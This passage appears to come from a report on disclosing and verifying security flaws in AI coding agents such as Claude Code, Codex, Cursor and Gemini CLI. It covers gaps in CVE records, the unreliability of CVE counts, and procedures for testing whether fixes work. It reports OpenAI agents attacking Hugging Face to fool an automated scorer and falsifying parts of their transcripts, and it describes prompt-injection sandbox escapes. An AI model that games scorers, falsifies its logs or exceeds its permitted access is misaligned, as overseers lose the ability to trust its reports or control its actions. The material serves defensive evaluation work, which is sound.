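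Fear of helping attackers cannot explain the omission either. OpenAI's report describes several of the attacks in enough detail to give a skilled reader a head start, and it appeared 30 days after JFrog's first batch of advisories but only 14 days after the advisory for CVE-2026-66384. A list of versions and CVEs would have been more useful to administrators than those descriptions, and less useful to attackers.

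### What outside investigators could check

OpenAI invited METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to examine the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe six days of work at OpenAI's offices in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged on an improvised message board. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.

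Their report includes numbers missing from OpenAI's. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, of which about 1,200 used the message board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The two reports also differ on the motive. OpenAI writes that the agents wanted to find the solutions to their tasks online, while Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. The difference matters because hiding the answers better would not stop an agent that is trying to fool the scorer.

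Wijk and colleagues also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI, by contrast, writes that no attempt it observed had altered the logs its graders and monitors see. The two statements may refer to different copies of the logs. Still, anyone who relies on an agent's transcript to establish what happened should compare it with records the agent could not influence.

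The investigation focused on 7 to 13 July, so it did not cover the earlier incidents in training or the attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI set these limits, although the investigators say the agreed period began on 26 June. OpenAI's response and its planned repairs were also out of scope. The investigators did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication or check its claims. The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of why staff let the tests continue after the June alert and of how much safer its models are with the normal safeguards.

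OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note in the text. They also acknowledge that they made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in, but they stand by their findings. When they pointed out that their data was incomplete, OpenAI responded by inviting them back and giving them a fuller set.

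A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* criticised OpenAI for imposing restrictive terms while taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators of serious incidents to have the same access and editorial independence as the US agency that investigates air crashes, by law if necessary. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outsiders to conduct a broader inquiry than it was able to carry out, establishing whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the developer's countermeasures would work. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and that a narrower investigation can provide basic facts sooner.

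Even the broader inquiry would not replace an advisory. Wijk and colleagues studied how the agents behaved and had no reason to list vulnerable Artifactory versions. A company that runs its own Artifactory server still depends on JFrog for that list, and on OpenAI to identify which of the listed flaws OpenAI's agents used.

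## What outsiders cannot judge when details are missing

As with Artifactory, users can usually install a fix even if the advisory has gaps. But each missing detail leaves outsiders unable to answer a particular question about the product, its history or its vendor.

| Missing detail | Question that stays open | Mistake that can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Affected range | Was this installation vulnerable in the past? | A team replaces its keys for nothing, or keeps using stolen ones |
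| Required settings | Were people with the default settings at risk? | A buyer overlooks an unsafe default, or blames a product for a risk that users had to switch on |
| Flawed component | Which other products have the same flaw? | A team repairs one program and leaves the same code in another |
| Reproduction steps | Does the fix work? | Users rely on a fix that stops only the attack in the original report |
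| Dates of the report and the fix | How quickly did the vendor act? | Observers praise a slow vendor or criticise a fast one |

### Gaps in real records

CVE-2025-61260 is a flaw in Codex that let a hostile project run commands, because Codex loaded the project's own settings files without asking. GitLab lists all versions up to and including 0.23.0 as affected and says there is no solution yet. Snyk's *Arbitrary Code Injection Affecting @openai/codex package, versions &lt;0.23.0* (2026) lists only earlier versions and tells users to upgrade to 0.23.0. A team that pinned 0.23.0 can move to a later release, which neither database lists as affected, but it still won't know whether its build server was vulnerable while running 0.23.0 or whether to replace the keys stored there.

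The record for CVE-2026-55607, the macOS sandbox escape in Claude Code, is much more useful. vuln.today's *claude code* gives the affected range as 2.1.38 to 2.1.162. Mac users can check whether they ran an affected version, and anyone who never ran anything later than 2.1.37 can rule this flaw out.

Even careful researchers can misjudge a product if they do not know its required settings or how it is normally installed. Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, compared five products that isolate AI-written code from the computer it runs on. They assumed that users of one product, Daytona, installed Ubuntu's copy of runc, and first concluded that these users would never receive fixes for three flaws in it. Daytona's instructions tell users to install Docker, which includes a repaired copy. The researchers corrected their verdict, which now applies only to people who do not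 follow the instructions.

Their comparison also shows why a component's name and version matter. The product arrakis uses a program called Cloud Hypervisor, and both the program and its pinned version are public, so Andronchik and Lokhmakov could establish that arrakis had stayed on one version for at least 471 days and lacked fixes for two serious flaws. They could determine less about e2b, which adds its own changes to a program called Firecracker. The release notes do not list which security fixes e2b has copied into its version, so the researchers could not tell whether it contained the fix for one known flaw. They could judge even less about e2b's hosted service, because e2b does not publish the version it runs.

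An outsider needs either reproduction steps or the source code to find out whether a fix is complete. In 2023, the developers of gVisor, another sandbox program, replaced some predictable random numbers that could leak information. In April 2026, they extended the fix to five more places with the same weakness. Users who knew only the number of the first fixed version had no reason to suspect that the fix was incomplete.

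A disclosure timeline is easy to misread when a date is missing. The Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex Improper Neutralization of Control Sequences Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) lists 2 June 2026 as the date researchers reported a Codex flaw and 10 September as the date the advisory appeared. OpenAI has released a fix, but the timeline omits the release date, so the fix could have taken anywhere from a day to 100 days.

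Even a complete set of public dates may not show how quickly a developer responded to a flaw, because that requires the date of the private report. Many vendors release a fix and its advisory together, so the time from disclosure to patch is zero however long the researcher waited in private. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found a time of zero for all the recent flaws in runc, Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor, and called it an artefact of the data. For four flaws in gVisor the figure was negative, because Google had released the fixes between 165 and 458 days before the CVEs became public.

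### The Black Hat Asia reports

A study presented at the Black Hat Asia conference in 2026 gives buyers who cannot answer these questions good reason not to rely on CVE counts instead. In *Bad Vibes*, Ashkenazi and Tsukerman list the flaws they reported in 22 coding agents and related tools, and the CVEs that resulted. Both work for Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products.

| Type of flaw | Reports | CVEs | CVEs only reserved |
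|---|---|---|---|
| Running commands the agent should have blocked | 26 | 7 | 5 |
| Reaching files the agent should have protected | 42 | 9 | 5 |
| Sandbox escape | 13 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 81 | 17 | 10 |

These totals are sums of the rows in the study's summary tables. The slides' own totals differ slightly, with 82 reports in the tables, "81+" in the closing remarks, and 18 CVEs. More than half of the CVEs were only reserved, so a member of the public searching for them at the time would have found seven records.

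The results for individual products vary much more:

| Product | Reports | CVEs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 14 | 3 |
| Cursor | 13 | 3 |
| Codex | 10 | 0 |
| Kiro | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini CLI | 6 | 0 |
| Antigravity | 5 | 0 |
| Roo Code, Cline, Crush, KiloCode and OpenCode combined | 8 | 7, all reserved |

These CVEs don't show how many flaws the researchers reported in each product. Going by CVEs alone, Claude Code and Cursor look equally flawed and Codex looks clean, but the researchers reported ten flaws in Codex and 13 in Cursor. The contrast is sharper among smaller vendors, where Cline had two CVEs from two reports and Kiro had none from nine.

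The missing CVEs do not mean that vendors rejected the reports. Ashkenazi and Tsukerman received about $50,000 in bounties from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Cursor, so OpenAI and Google evidently considered some of the reports valid. The researchers say that most large vendors fixed flaws quickly but were slow to assign CVEs.

The difference in CVE counts is too small to show that vendors treat sandbox escapes differently from other flaws, although sandbox escapes seem least likely to receive a CVE. The 13 sandbox escape reports, all concerning five products from Anthropic, OpenAI, Cursor and Google, led to one CVE, for Claude Code. The same products received five CVEs for their 35 other reports. At that rate, 13 reports would produce about two CVEs, one more than the sandbox escapes received.

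The study does not state how much time the researchers spent on each product, so 14 reports for Claude Code and ten for Codex are not evidence that Codex is safer. The tables do not separate reports that a vendor accepted from those it rejected or already knew about, and vendors may have assigned more CVEs since the tables were compiled. Palo Alto Networks benefits if customers believe that agents have many hidden flaws, although the comparison between reports and CVEs does not depend on how serious each flaw was.

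Codex received no CVEs for these ten reports, but it has received them for other flaws. OSV's *CVE-2025-59532* (2025) records an earlier sandbox flaw in Codex, and the flaw that the Zero Day Initiative published in September 2026 also has a CVE. This makes it harder to attribute the missing CVEs to a fixed policy.

### How a safer product can have more CVEs

Four quantities determine how many CVEs a product has:

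Public CVEs = flaws present × share found × share accepted × share assigned

The share found is the proportion of all flaws that researchers or the vendor's staff have discovered. The share accepted is the proportion of discovered flaws that the vendor agrees are vulnerabilities. The share assigned is the proportion of accepted flaws that receive a public CVE. Only the share found measures how flawed the product is, and nobody knows its value.

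In a hypothetical comparison, Product A has half as many flaws as Product B, and its maker is more willing to accept reports and publish CVEs.

| Step | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws present | 50 | 100 |
| Found | 40%, leaving 20 | 20%, leaving 20 |
| Accepted | 80%, leaving 16 | 50%, leaving 10 |
| Assigned a public CVE | 75%, leaving 12 | 20%, leaving 2 |

Product A is safer than Product B but has six times as many CVEs. The number of reports would not have helped a buyer choose between them either, because both have 20.

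*AGENTLENS* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern from an automated audit of five open-source agents. The same tool searched all five, so the search effort is more comparable across agents than at Black Hat. The tool counted a suspected flaw only if it could trigger it in a running copy of the agent. Security experts then reviewed the results.

| Agent | Confirmed flaws | CVEs so far |
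|---|---|---|
| Goose | 12 | 0 |
| Roo Code | 10 | 5 |
| Aider | 8 | 4 |
| Cline | 8 | 0 |
| MetaGPT | 6 | 3 |

Goose had the most confirmed flaws and no CVEs, while MetaGPT had the fewest flaws and three CVEs. Lv and colleagues are still withholding details of undisclosed flaws, so the last column may change. The share of a product's flaws that receive CVEs can also differ greatly between studies. Cline has no CVEs here, but both reports about it in the Black Hat study led to a reserved CVE.

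A CVE count can be too high as well as too low. One of Aider's four CVEs covers unsafe database code that the agent wrote after reading an attacker's coding guidelines. Another vendor might have treated this as poor model output and declined to assign a CVE.

The share of flaws found depends heavily on who is looking. *Agentic ProbLLMs* (2026) describes a project that documented more than two dozen new flaws in coding assistants during August 2025. The number of known flaws rose that month because one project had concentrated on finding them, not because the assistants had become less secure.

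The last step also takes time. By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws that its models found in other people's open-source software (Anthropic, 2026). It knew of fixes for 97, and 88 of those had a CVE or GHSA. That is about 91% of the fixed flaws but less than 6% of all those reported. Most of these projects are not coding agents, but the same delay can affect any product whose flaws researchers have only recently reported.

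Definitions can change too. In May, Anthropic counted identifiers only for fixed flaws. By November, it was counting identifiers for unfixed flaws as well, and a single flaw could have both a CVE and a GHSA. Someone who compared the two figures would mistake an increase caused partly by the new definition for faster work by maintainers.

### Different totals for the same product

Even the number of existing CVEs is hard to establish. One vulnerability tracker has two pages for Claude Code because databases spell the vendor's name in two ways, and a buyer who found only one would not know that the other existed. *Anthropics claude-code Vulnerabilities* lists 34 CVE records, and *Anthropic claude code Vulnerabilities* lists 26. The total is between 34 and 60, depending on how many records appear on both pages.

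Databases can also list one flaw twice, as GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Openai/Codex package* does with a sandbox flaw that has two entries under the same title. Other flaws have no CVE to count. The security company Aikido lists a flaw in Codex's Linux sandbox, fixed in version 0.81.0, that left some sensitive folders writable. Aikido labels the entry "Pre-CVE" and rates the risk as low.

The choice of database matters just as much. Andronchik and Lokhmakov searched OSV for the five sandbox programs in their study and found nothing for four of them. Three of those four, Firecracker, Cloud Hypervisor and gVisor, had CVEs in other databases. A researcher who used only OSV would have concluded that these three had no reported vulnerabilities.

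Outsiders can roughly estimate how many flaws a product has by comparing two independent searches, but they need enough detail to recognise when two reports describe the same flaw. This is difficult if the advisories omit the component and the type of error. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws and a second team finds 15, including five of the first team's 20. The second team found a quarter of the flaws already known. If it also found about a quarter of all the flaws in the product, the product has about 60. Biologists estimate the size of animal populations the same way. The estimate will be too low if both teams look for the same easy flaws, as they often do.

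Outsiders can learn more about a program from what its CVE records describe than from how many there are. For example, Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that several runc flaws, years apart, involved the same weakness in how the program attaches folders to a container. This pattern suggests that runc's developers have fixed individual cases without removing the cause. Outsiders can see such a pattern only if the vendor publishes the type of error each time.

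### Research that relies on public records

Tests that researchers build from CVE records have the same gaps. Lv and colleagues wanted to know how many real flaws their tool would miss. Since nobody has a complete list of the flaws in any agent, they used public CVE records for OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. They chose flaws that affected one version, had clear security consequences and could be reproduced on Linux. After removing duplicates, they had 20.

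The tool found 15 of the 20 flaws and reported no false positives. In three attempts on its own, Claude Opus 4.6, the model inside the tool, found zero, two and two. This suggests the tool did not simply rely on the model's memory of published CVEs, although Lv and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have seen them in training.

The 75% success rate is based on only 20 flaws, so a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 53% to 89%. A larger benchmark would narrow that interval but would not remove the bias toward flaws that someone has already discovered, which may be easier to find than those that remain unknown. The tool's success rate across all of OpenClaw's flaws could therefore be lower. Lv and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark "covers only selected public CVEs".

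Vendors influence such a benchmark through the details they publish. Researchers can't easily match a flaw to a particular version if its record doesn't say which versions it affects, or test the flaw without information on how to trigger it. If a vendor fixes a flaw silently, it doesn't enter the benchmark. The tool also depends on these records, because it identifies the components in an agent's code and then searches public vulnerability databases for known weaknesses in similar components. Poor records can make the tool less effective and also hide some of what it misses.

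Andronchik and Lokhmakov used CVEs as one of six measures of how well sandbox programs isolate code. They counted four CVEs for runc over two years, three for gVisor, two each for Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor, and none for libkrun. They refused to rank libkrun, because a zero could mean that it has no flaws, that nobody has looked, or that its developers fixed flaws silently. They thought it most likely that nobody had looked, since they found no public programme of automated testing for libkrun.

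This caution is sensible, but some of it should also apply to the other four programs. Google has often taken a long time to publish CVEs for gVisor, so some flaws it fixed during the study period may not have one yet, and gVisor's count of three could rise without any change to its code. The researchers reduce the effect of missing CVEs by not combining their six measures into one score. Their measurements of which parts of the host computer each sandbox exposes do not depend on published CVEs.

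*Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) uses advisories to study how often AI coding agents help write security fixes. It starts with code changes cited in GitHub's reviewed advisories, then looks for signs that an agent took part, such as a credit in the description of the change. It leaves out fixes without an advisory, so its result will not represent security fixes in general if developers who use agents are more or less likely than others to publish advisories.

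### Testing OpenAI's claim about the Codex sandbox

Outsiders can verify a lot about the earlier Codex flaw, CVE-2025-59532, because OpenAI published good details. Codex could accept a folder chosen by the model as its workspace, even if that folder was outside the one where the user had started. The limit on writing files was then based on the wrong folder. GCVE's *GHSA-w5fx-fh39-j5rw* (2025), a copy of OpenAI's advisory, gives the advisory's publication date as 19 September 2025, credits Tzanko Matev of Codetracer with the report and links to the code change that fixed the flaw.

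OpenAI also claimed that the flaw did not affect the sandbox's block on network access. This was an important reassurance because an agent that can read private files but cannot connect to the internet has a harder time stealing them. Codex is open source, so outsiders can test much of what OpenAI published.

| OpenAI's statement | What an outsider can test | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
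| The flaw affects versions 0.2.0 to 0.38.0 | Whether the first and last of these versions have the flaw, and whether the version before 0.2.0 does not | Very little, because anyone can read the code |
| Version 0.39.0 fixes it | Whether the same attempt now fails, and what the linked code change does | Whether another route leads to the same result |
| The network block still worked | Whether a sandboxed command in an affected version can reach an outside server | Whether the block held on systems and settings that nobody tested |

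The network claim is also narrower than it may sound. A sandboxed command could write a file outside the workspace, and another program might later run that file without a sandbox. The file's code could then use the network normally. OpenAI's statement can be accurate about the sandboxed command without ruling out that an attacker used this route to send data off the computer.

Similarly, a successful test of version 0.39.0 would not have shown that the rest of the sandbox was sound. According to Aikido, the separate flaw in the Linux sandbox was in every version from 0.1.0 to 0.80.0, so it remained for another 41 numbered releases.

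The dates on the advisory and the CVE record show when OpenAI told the public about the flaw, but not when Matev reported it, so outsiders cannot use them to work out how quickly the company responded. Matev could independently confirm the date of the report. Testing also cannot show whether an attacker used the flaw on someone's laptop, and OpenAI may not know either, because Codex ran on the user's own machine.

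If the same flaw had existed in Codex cloud, outsiders would have had much more trouble checking what OpenAI said about it. They could test the service as it runs today, but they could not install last year's version.

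## Checking that a fix works

A fix can stop the attack in the original report but leave a closely related one working. An independent evaluator, such as a customer's security team, a government institute or another researcher, can check for this by running the old and new versions side by side. These checks matter most for unattended agents in build pipelines.

### The Black Hat USA findings

In August 2026, Elad Meged of Novee Security presented attacks on three coding agents at the Black Hat USA conference. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) reports that Meged tested each agent against its vendor's own repository with default settings, so no vendor could blame a customer's configuration.

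Fixing Claude Code took three rounds. First, its check on shell commands mishandled an option of a permitted program, which let an attacker run code. After Anthropic removed the agent's shell access, Meged extracted secrets through read commands that needed no approval. Finally, he used a website that Claude Code's web tool treated as approved, although anyone can publish files there. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, reports that Anthropic released several patches before it assigned CVE-2026-54316.

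MITRE's record of that CVE describes only the website flaw. It lists versions from 0.2.54 up to, but not including, 2.1.163, and gives a medium severity score of 6.0. A team that tested only for that flaw would learn nothing about the two earlier ones. Each patch may have closed its intended route, but an outsider's text could still make the agent give away a secret. An evaluator should therefore test for that outcome as well as for the reported route.

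The public records of the Gemini CLI flaws also differ in what they cover. OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), a copy of Google's advisory of 24 April, describes two errors. In unattended runs, Gemini CLI automatically trusted the settings in any project folder it opened. In the mode that approves every action, it also ignored the user's detailed list of permitted tools. Google fixed both in version 0.39.1 and scored the advisory 10.0. The CVE appeared 61 days later, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026) describes only the first error. Witts also reports a weakness that let a command read secrets held by the program that started it. Neither text mentions this weakness, so only a test can show whether 0.39.1 fixed it.

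In OpenAI's Codex workflow, one stage could write to a file that a second stage, with more access, loaded as trusted instructions. OpenAI split the stages into isolated jobs and documented the file as an untrusted input. This suggests that OpenAI considers loading the file intended behaviour and sees the surrounding workflow as the problem. Witts writes that all the vulnerabilities have been patched, while Underhill warns that organisations with similar workflows may still be vulnerable. Underhill's warning is safer to follow, because changing OpenAI's repository does not fix anyone else's. Those organisations have no fixed version of Codex to compare with an old one, so they need to test their own workflows.

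Attackers have used this class of flaw. *One GitHub Issue, Production Credentials*, a post on the small website trackr.live, attributes the February 2026 theft of Cline's publishing token to a compromised workflow that ran Claude Code.

### The test procedure

The steps below assume that the vendor has published the affected range and enough detail to trigger the flaw harmlessly.

1. Obtain the last affected release and the first fixed one from the vendor's official source, and record a checksum for each. Neighbouring releases keep unrelated changes to a minimum. Switch off automatic updates, or the old release may replace itself during the test.
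2. Install each release in a disposable virtual machine that holds no real passwords, keys or personal files. Allow connections only to the model service and to a test server that the evaluator controls.
3. Confirm the flaw in the affected release by a harmless sign, such as an empty file in a place where the agent should not be able to write.
4. Run the same test on the fixed release from the same starting state, with the same model and settings.
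5. Give the fixed release an ordinary task to confirm that the agent still works.
6. Try related cases on the fixed release.
7. Record the environment and keep the logs, including those of failed attempts.
8. Report anything that still fails to the vendor privately, as a new flaw with its own disclosure deadline.

The evaluator should also test the isolation before relying on it. Anthropic's evaluation machines were online by mistake for months, and Claude reached real companies from them.

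The ordinary task in step 5 guards against a false pass, because an agent that cannot do anything will also pass a security test. Google warned that some workflows might "fail silently" after the Gemini CLI update because the agent could no longer use the tools they depended on.

Step 3 matters because a clean result on the fixed release means little without it.

| Affected release | Fixed release | What the result means |
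|---|---|---|
| Flaw appears | Flaw absent | The fix stops this case |
| Flaw appears | Flaw appears | The fix is incomplete, or the new version is not the one running |
| Flaw absent | Flaw absent | The test did not reproduce the flaw and shows nothing about the fix |
| Flaw absent | Flaw appears | The update introduced a flaw, or the evaluator mixed up the machines |

A pass also applies only to the settings used in the test. Gemini CLI 0.39.1 has a setting that makes it trust the project folder again. Google recommends this setting for pipelines that handle only trusted input. A team that turns it on in a pipeline that accepts changes from strangers brings back much of the original risk, even though it is running a fixed version. Teams should therefore repeat the test with the settings they use.

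They should also test the copy they run. Anthropic's advisory for CVE-2026-54316, as reproduced in Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-50594*, includes the usual note that automatic updates have delivered the fix. But Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54316* lists Claude Code 2.1.138 as part of OpenShift Dev Spaces, a Red Hat product for developers, and marks the fix there as deferred. Updating Claude Code on a laptop does not update that bundled copy.

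### Choosing related cases

Testing related cases shows whether the developers removed the cause of a flaw or only blocked one example. Fixes that add an entry to a list of forbidden commands are especially suspect. Rashidi summarises a study of 1,709 such lists from GitHub, in which a language model proposed ways around each list and the researchers' system ran them in a sandbox to check them. Depending on the type of bypass, 69.0% to 98.6% of the lists were fragile.

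When checking a fix, it helps to test other tools in the same product. Microsoft (2026) found that the Claude Code action for GitHub could expose a pipeline's secrets when it processed outsiders' text. According to trackr.live, this happened because Claude Code restricted its file-reading tool less strictly than its shell tool, and version 2.1.128 fixed the problem. That version still contained the website flaw, as did the copy that Red Hat ships. A team that checked only for the flaw Microsoft found could have judged 2.1.128 safe for its pipeline.

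Past flaws suggest other things to vary:

| What to vary | Flaw that such a test could have caught |
|---|---|
| The tool that performs the action | Claude Code's file reader exposed secrets that its shell tool withheld |
| The location of a protected file | Cursor overlooked Git settings in a folder with an unexpected name |
| Whether the file exists at the start | Claude Code did not protect a settings file that was missing at startup |
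| Whether the security check can finish | Cursor wrote to a file without approval when its path check failed |
| Whether the program restarts | Antigravity ran a task file that the agent had written once the user reopened the project |

Cursor's record in 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell an incomplete fix from a new flaw. Hyrax, which sells code review, claims that Cursor fixed "the same underlying flaw" three times that year. The CVE records confirm repeated fixes, but describe different errors:

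- MITRE's *CVE-2026-31854* (2026) covers a way around the list of permitted commands, fixed in version 2.0.
- MITRE's *Cursor sandbox escape via Git hooks* (2026) covers missing protection for Git settings, fixed in 2.5.
- MITRE's *CVE-2026-50548* (2026) covers a working folder that the agent could set to a location outside the workspace, fixed in 3.0.
- MITRE's *Cursor Desktop sandbox escape via symlink and failed path canonicalization* (2026) covers the failed path check, also fixed in 3.0.

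The fix for Git settings is the one most likely to have been incomplete. Version 2.5 was supposed to protect them, but version 3.0.0 had to close the gap that Cohen and colleagues found in the path rules. If version 2.5 already had that gap, a test with differently named folders would have exposed it.

Flaws disclosed in other vendors' products are also worth testing for. The working-folder error closely resembles one that OpenAI disclosed in Codex in September 2025. The Hacker News' *Critical Cursor Flaws Could Let Prompt Injection Escape Sandbox and Run Commands* (2026) dates Cursor 3.0 to 2 April 2026, more than six months later. Hyrax also describes a case in a Google repository, similar to the Codex workflow, in which an agent with few privileges could pass an outsider's instructions to an agent with more privileges.

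### Testing the boundary and testing the model

For an attack that uses prompt injection, an evaluator should test separately whether the product allows the harmful action and whether the model follows the planted instructions.

The evaluator can test the boundary without a language model, either by running a harmless command directly in the sandbox or by replacing the model with a script that always makes the same tool call. Most boundary flaws give the same result each time, so a few runs on each release are enough. Flaws that depend on timing, such as a file changing between the check and the write, need more runs.

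Whether a model obeys an injected instruction varies from one attempt to the next, so this test measures a rate. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no successes in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Trials without a success | Highest plausible success rate |
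|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Dividing three by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer for all but the smallest tests. An attack that works 5% of the time would fail in all thirty trials of a test about one time in five. In the test that Anthropic commissioned, Trajectory Labs ran each scenario ten times, so even if every attack in a scenario failed, the true success rate there could still be about 26%.

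The evaluator also needs the attack's success rate on the affected release. Suppose the attack succeeds three times in 30 on the affected release and never in 30 on the updated one. If the update had changed nothing, all three successes would still fall on the affected release about 12% of the time. With six successes instead of three, that probability drops to about 1%. An attack that rarely works on the affected release therefore needs many more trials before the evaluator can conclude that the fix works.

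These calculations assume independent trials and a constant success rate. A vendor can change a hosted model halfway through a test, so the evaluator should alternate between the two releases instead of finishing one before starting the other. The result also applies only to the text the evaluator used, not to a version an attacker has rewritten.

If the boundary is still open, better refusals make attacks succeed less often but do not fix the flaw. Even at a 1% success rate, an attacker whose text reaches 500 agents can expect about five successes.

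### When versions or steps are missing

Evaluators who do not know which releases are affected can often find out if they have a working test and access to old releases. They start with one release that has the flaw and one that does not, test the release halfway between them, and keep halving the gap. With 100 releases in between, this takes about seven tests. It works only if the flaw disappeared once and did not return.

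If the vendor gives no reproduction steps, a team can write a test from the documentation. For example, anyone could have found the empty-list flaw in Claude Code by following the documentation to set an empty list of approved hosts, then trying to reach their own server. A team that relies on a few documented protections can write a small automated test for each and run it on every new release. These tests will miss flaws that appear only under unusual conditions, but they will catch a protection that has stopped working altogether.

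Testing could also settle whether Claude Code 2.1.89 contains the fix for wildcard host lists. An evaluator who knew how to trigger the flaw could test 2.1.87, which Anthropic and Guan both consider vulnerable, then 2.1.89 and 2.1.90. Version 2.1.88 is harder to check because Anthropic withdrew it. Unofficial copies may have been altered, and an evaluator cannot rule that out without an official checksum.

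When an agent's source code is closed, the evaluator cannot read the change, as they could with an open-source agent, to see whether it removes the cause of the flaw or only blocks the reported example. They have to infer this by testing related cases, and have no way to know when they have tested enough.

Fixes to hosted agents are even harder to check. Outsiders can compare the service before and after a fix only if someone tested it before, and the researcher who reported the flaw may be the only person outside the company with such a result. Without an earlier result, evaluators can establish only that a particular attempt failed on a particular date. The vendor may also update some servers before others, so one customer's test can pass while another customer is still vulnerable. Evaluators need the vendor's permission for these tests and should use only their own accounts and data.

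### Pwn2Own Berlin 2026

Hacking contests also let outsiders test agents, with prize money and a referee. The Zero Day Initiative, part of the security vendor Trend Micro, runs one such contest, Pwn2Own. *Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin for 2026* (Childs, 2026) introduced a separate category for coding agents at the May contest.

The rules required contestants to exploit a vulnerability in the agent through something they controlled, such as a web page or repository, during "a common coding agent use case" (Rashidi). The rules excluded attacks that needed the agent to run in an unsafe mode or without permission checks, and attacks that manipulated the model without crossing a security boundary. A successful entry was therefore evidence of a flaw that ordinary users could encounter.

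Security Affairs' *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, Day Three* (2026) reports that three researchers exploited Codex with three different techniques. One of them, which used an error in how Codex neutralised its input, earned $40,000. Contestants exploited Cursor twice, and the Zero Day Initiative (2026) paid $30,000 for one of those entries. Hackread's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 Closes With $1.3 Million in Zero-Day Payouts* (2026) describes two working attacks on Claude Code, both using flaws that someone had already reported.

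The contest calls such a result a collision and pays less for it. For users, a collision can be more worrying than a new discovery, because it may mean the vendor knew about the flaw and had not fixed it in the version used in the contest. The number of successful attempts, like the number of CVEs, does not show which products are more secure.

Trend Micro's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026) traces the weaknesses in all three agents to overpowered developer tools and misplaced trust between agents and users. Trend Micro sells security products, but Meged's independent findings also point to misplaced trust.

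Daily Security Review's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 Closes with $1.3M in Zero-Day Prizes* (2026) says that vendors received the details immediately after each demonstration and have a set period to release fixes before full publication. But the Zero Day Initiative's advisory for a Codex flaw from the contest dates the report to 2 June, 17 days after the contest ended. The June date may refer to a formal step after an initial handover, but any measurement of OpenAI's response time depends on which date is used.

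The contest can also take only a limited number of entries, because its staff check each one, set up the equipment and watch the attack. Hackread's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 Hits Capacity as Rejected Hackers Release 0-Days* (2026) reports that one researcher tried for three weeks to register before learning that the event was full, and that some of those turned away published the flaws they had found instead. Most independent testing will therefore have to happen elsewhere, without a contest's rules to authorise it.

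### Legal protection and standard flaw reports

Researchers who test an agent outside a contest may face legal action or lose their accounts, especially if they test a hosted service. In May 2022, the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the main federal computer crime law for good-faith security research. The policy covers work designed to avoid harm, but it does not stop a company from suing or from closing an account for breach of its terms.

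Some vendors offer a safe harbour, a written promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow their disclosure rules. The promise usually covers only research within the scope of those rules, and agent flaws are often borderline. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* describes a way to persuade AI security tools that malicious code is safe to run. The researchers said their report was outside the scope of both companies' disclosure policies. An evaluator should therefore ask the vendor in writing whether its safe harbour covers related cases before testing them, particularly if the vendor has already declined a similar report.

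*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, recommends standard reports for flaws in AI systems and rules of conduct for researchers. It also calls for developers to run disclosure programmes with a wide scope and legal protection, and for shared infrastructure to pass reports to every developer whose systems might have the same flaw.

A standard report form for coding agents would help, because forms for ordinary software flaws rarely include which model was running or how often an attack succeeded. Sharing reports between vendors could also help. If Cursor's engineers had checked their own product when OpenAI disclosed the working-folder flaw in Codex, they might have found the similar error months before they released version 3.0. But OpenAI's advisory was already public, so sharing it more widely would have helped only if someone at Cursor had acted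 on it.
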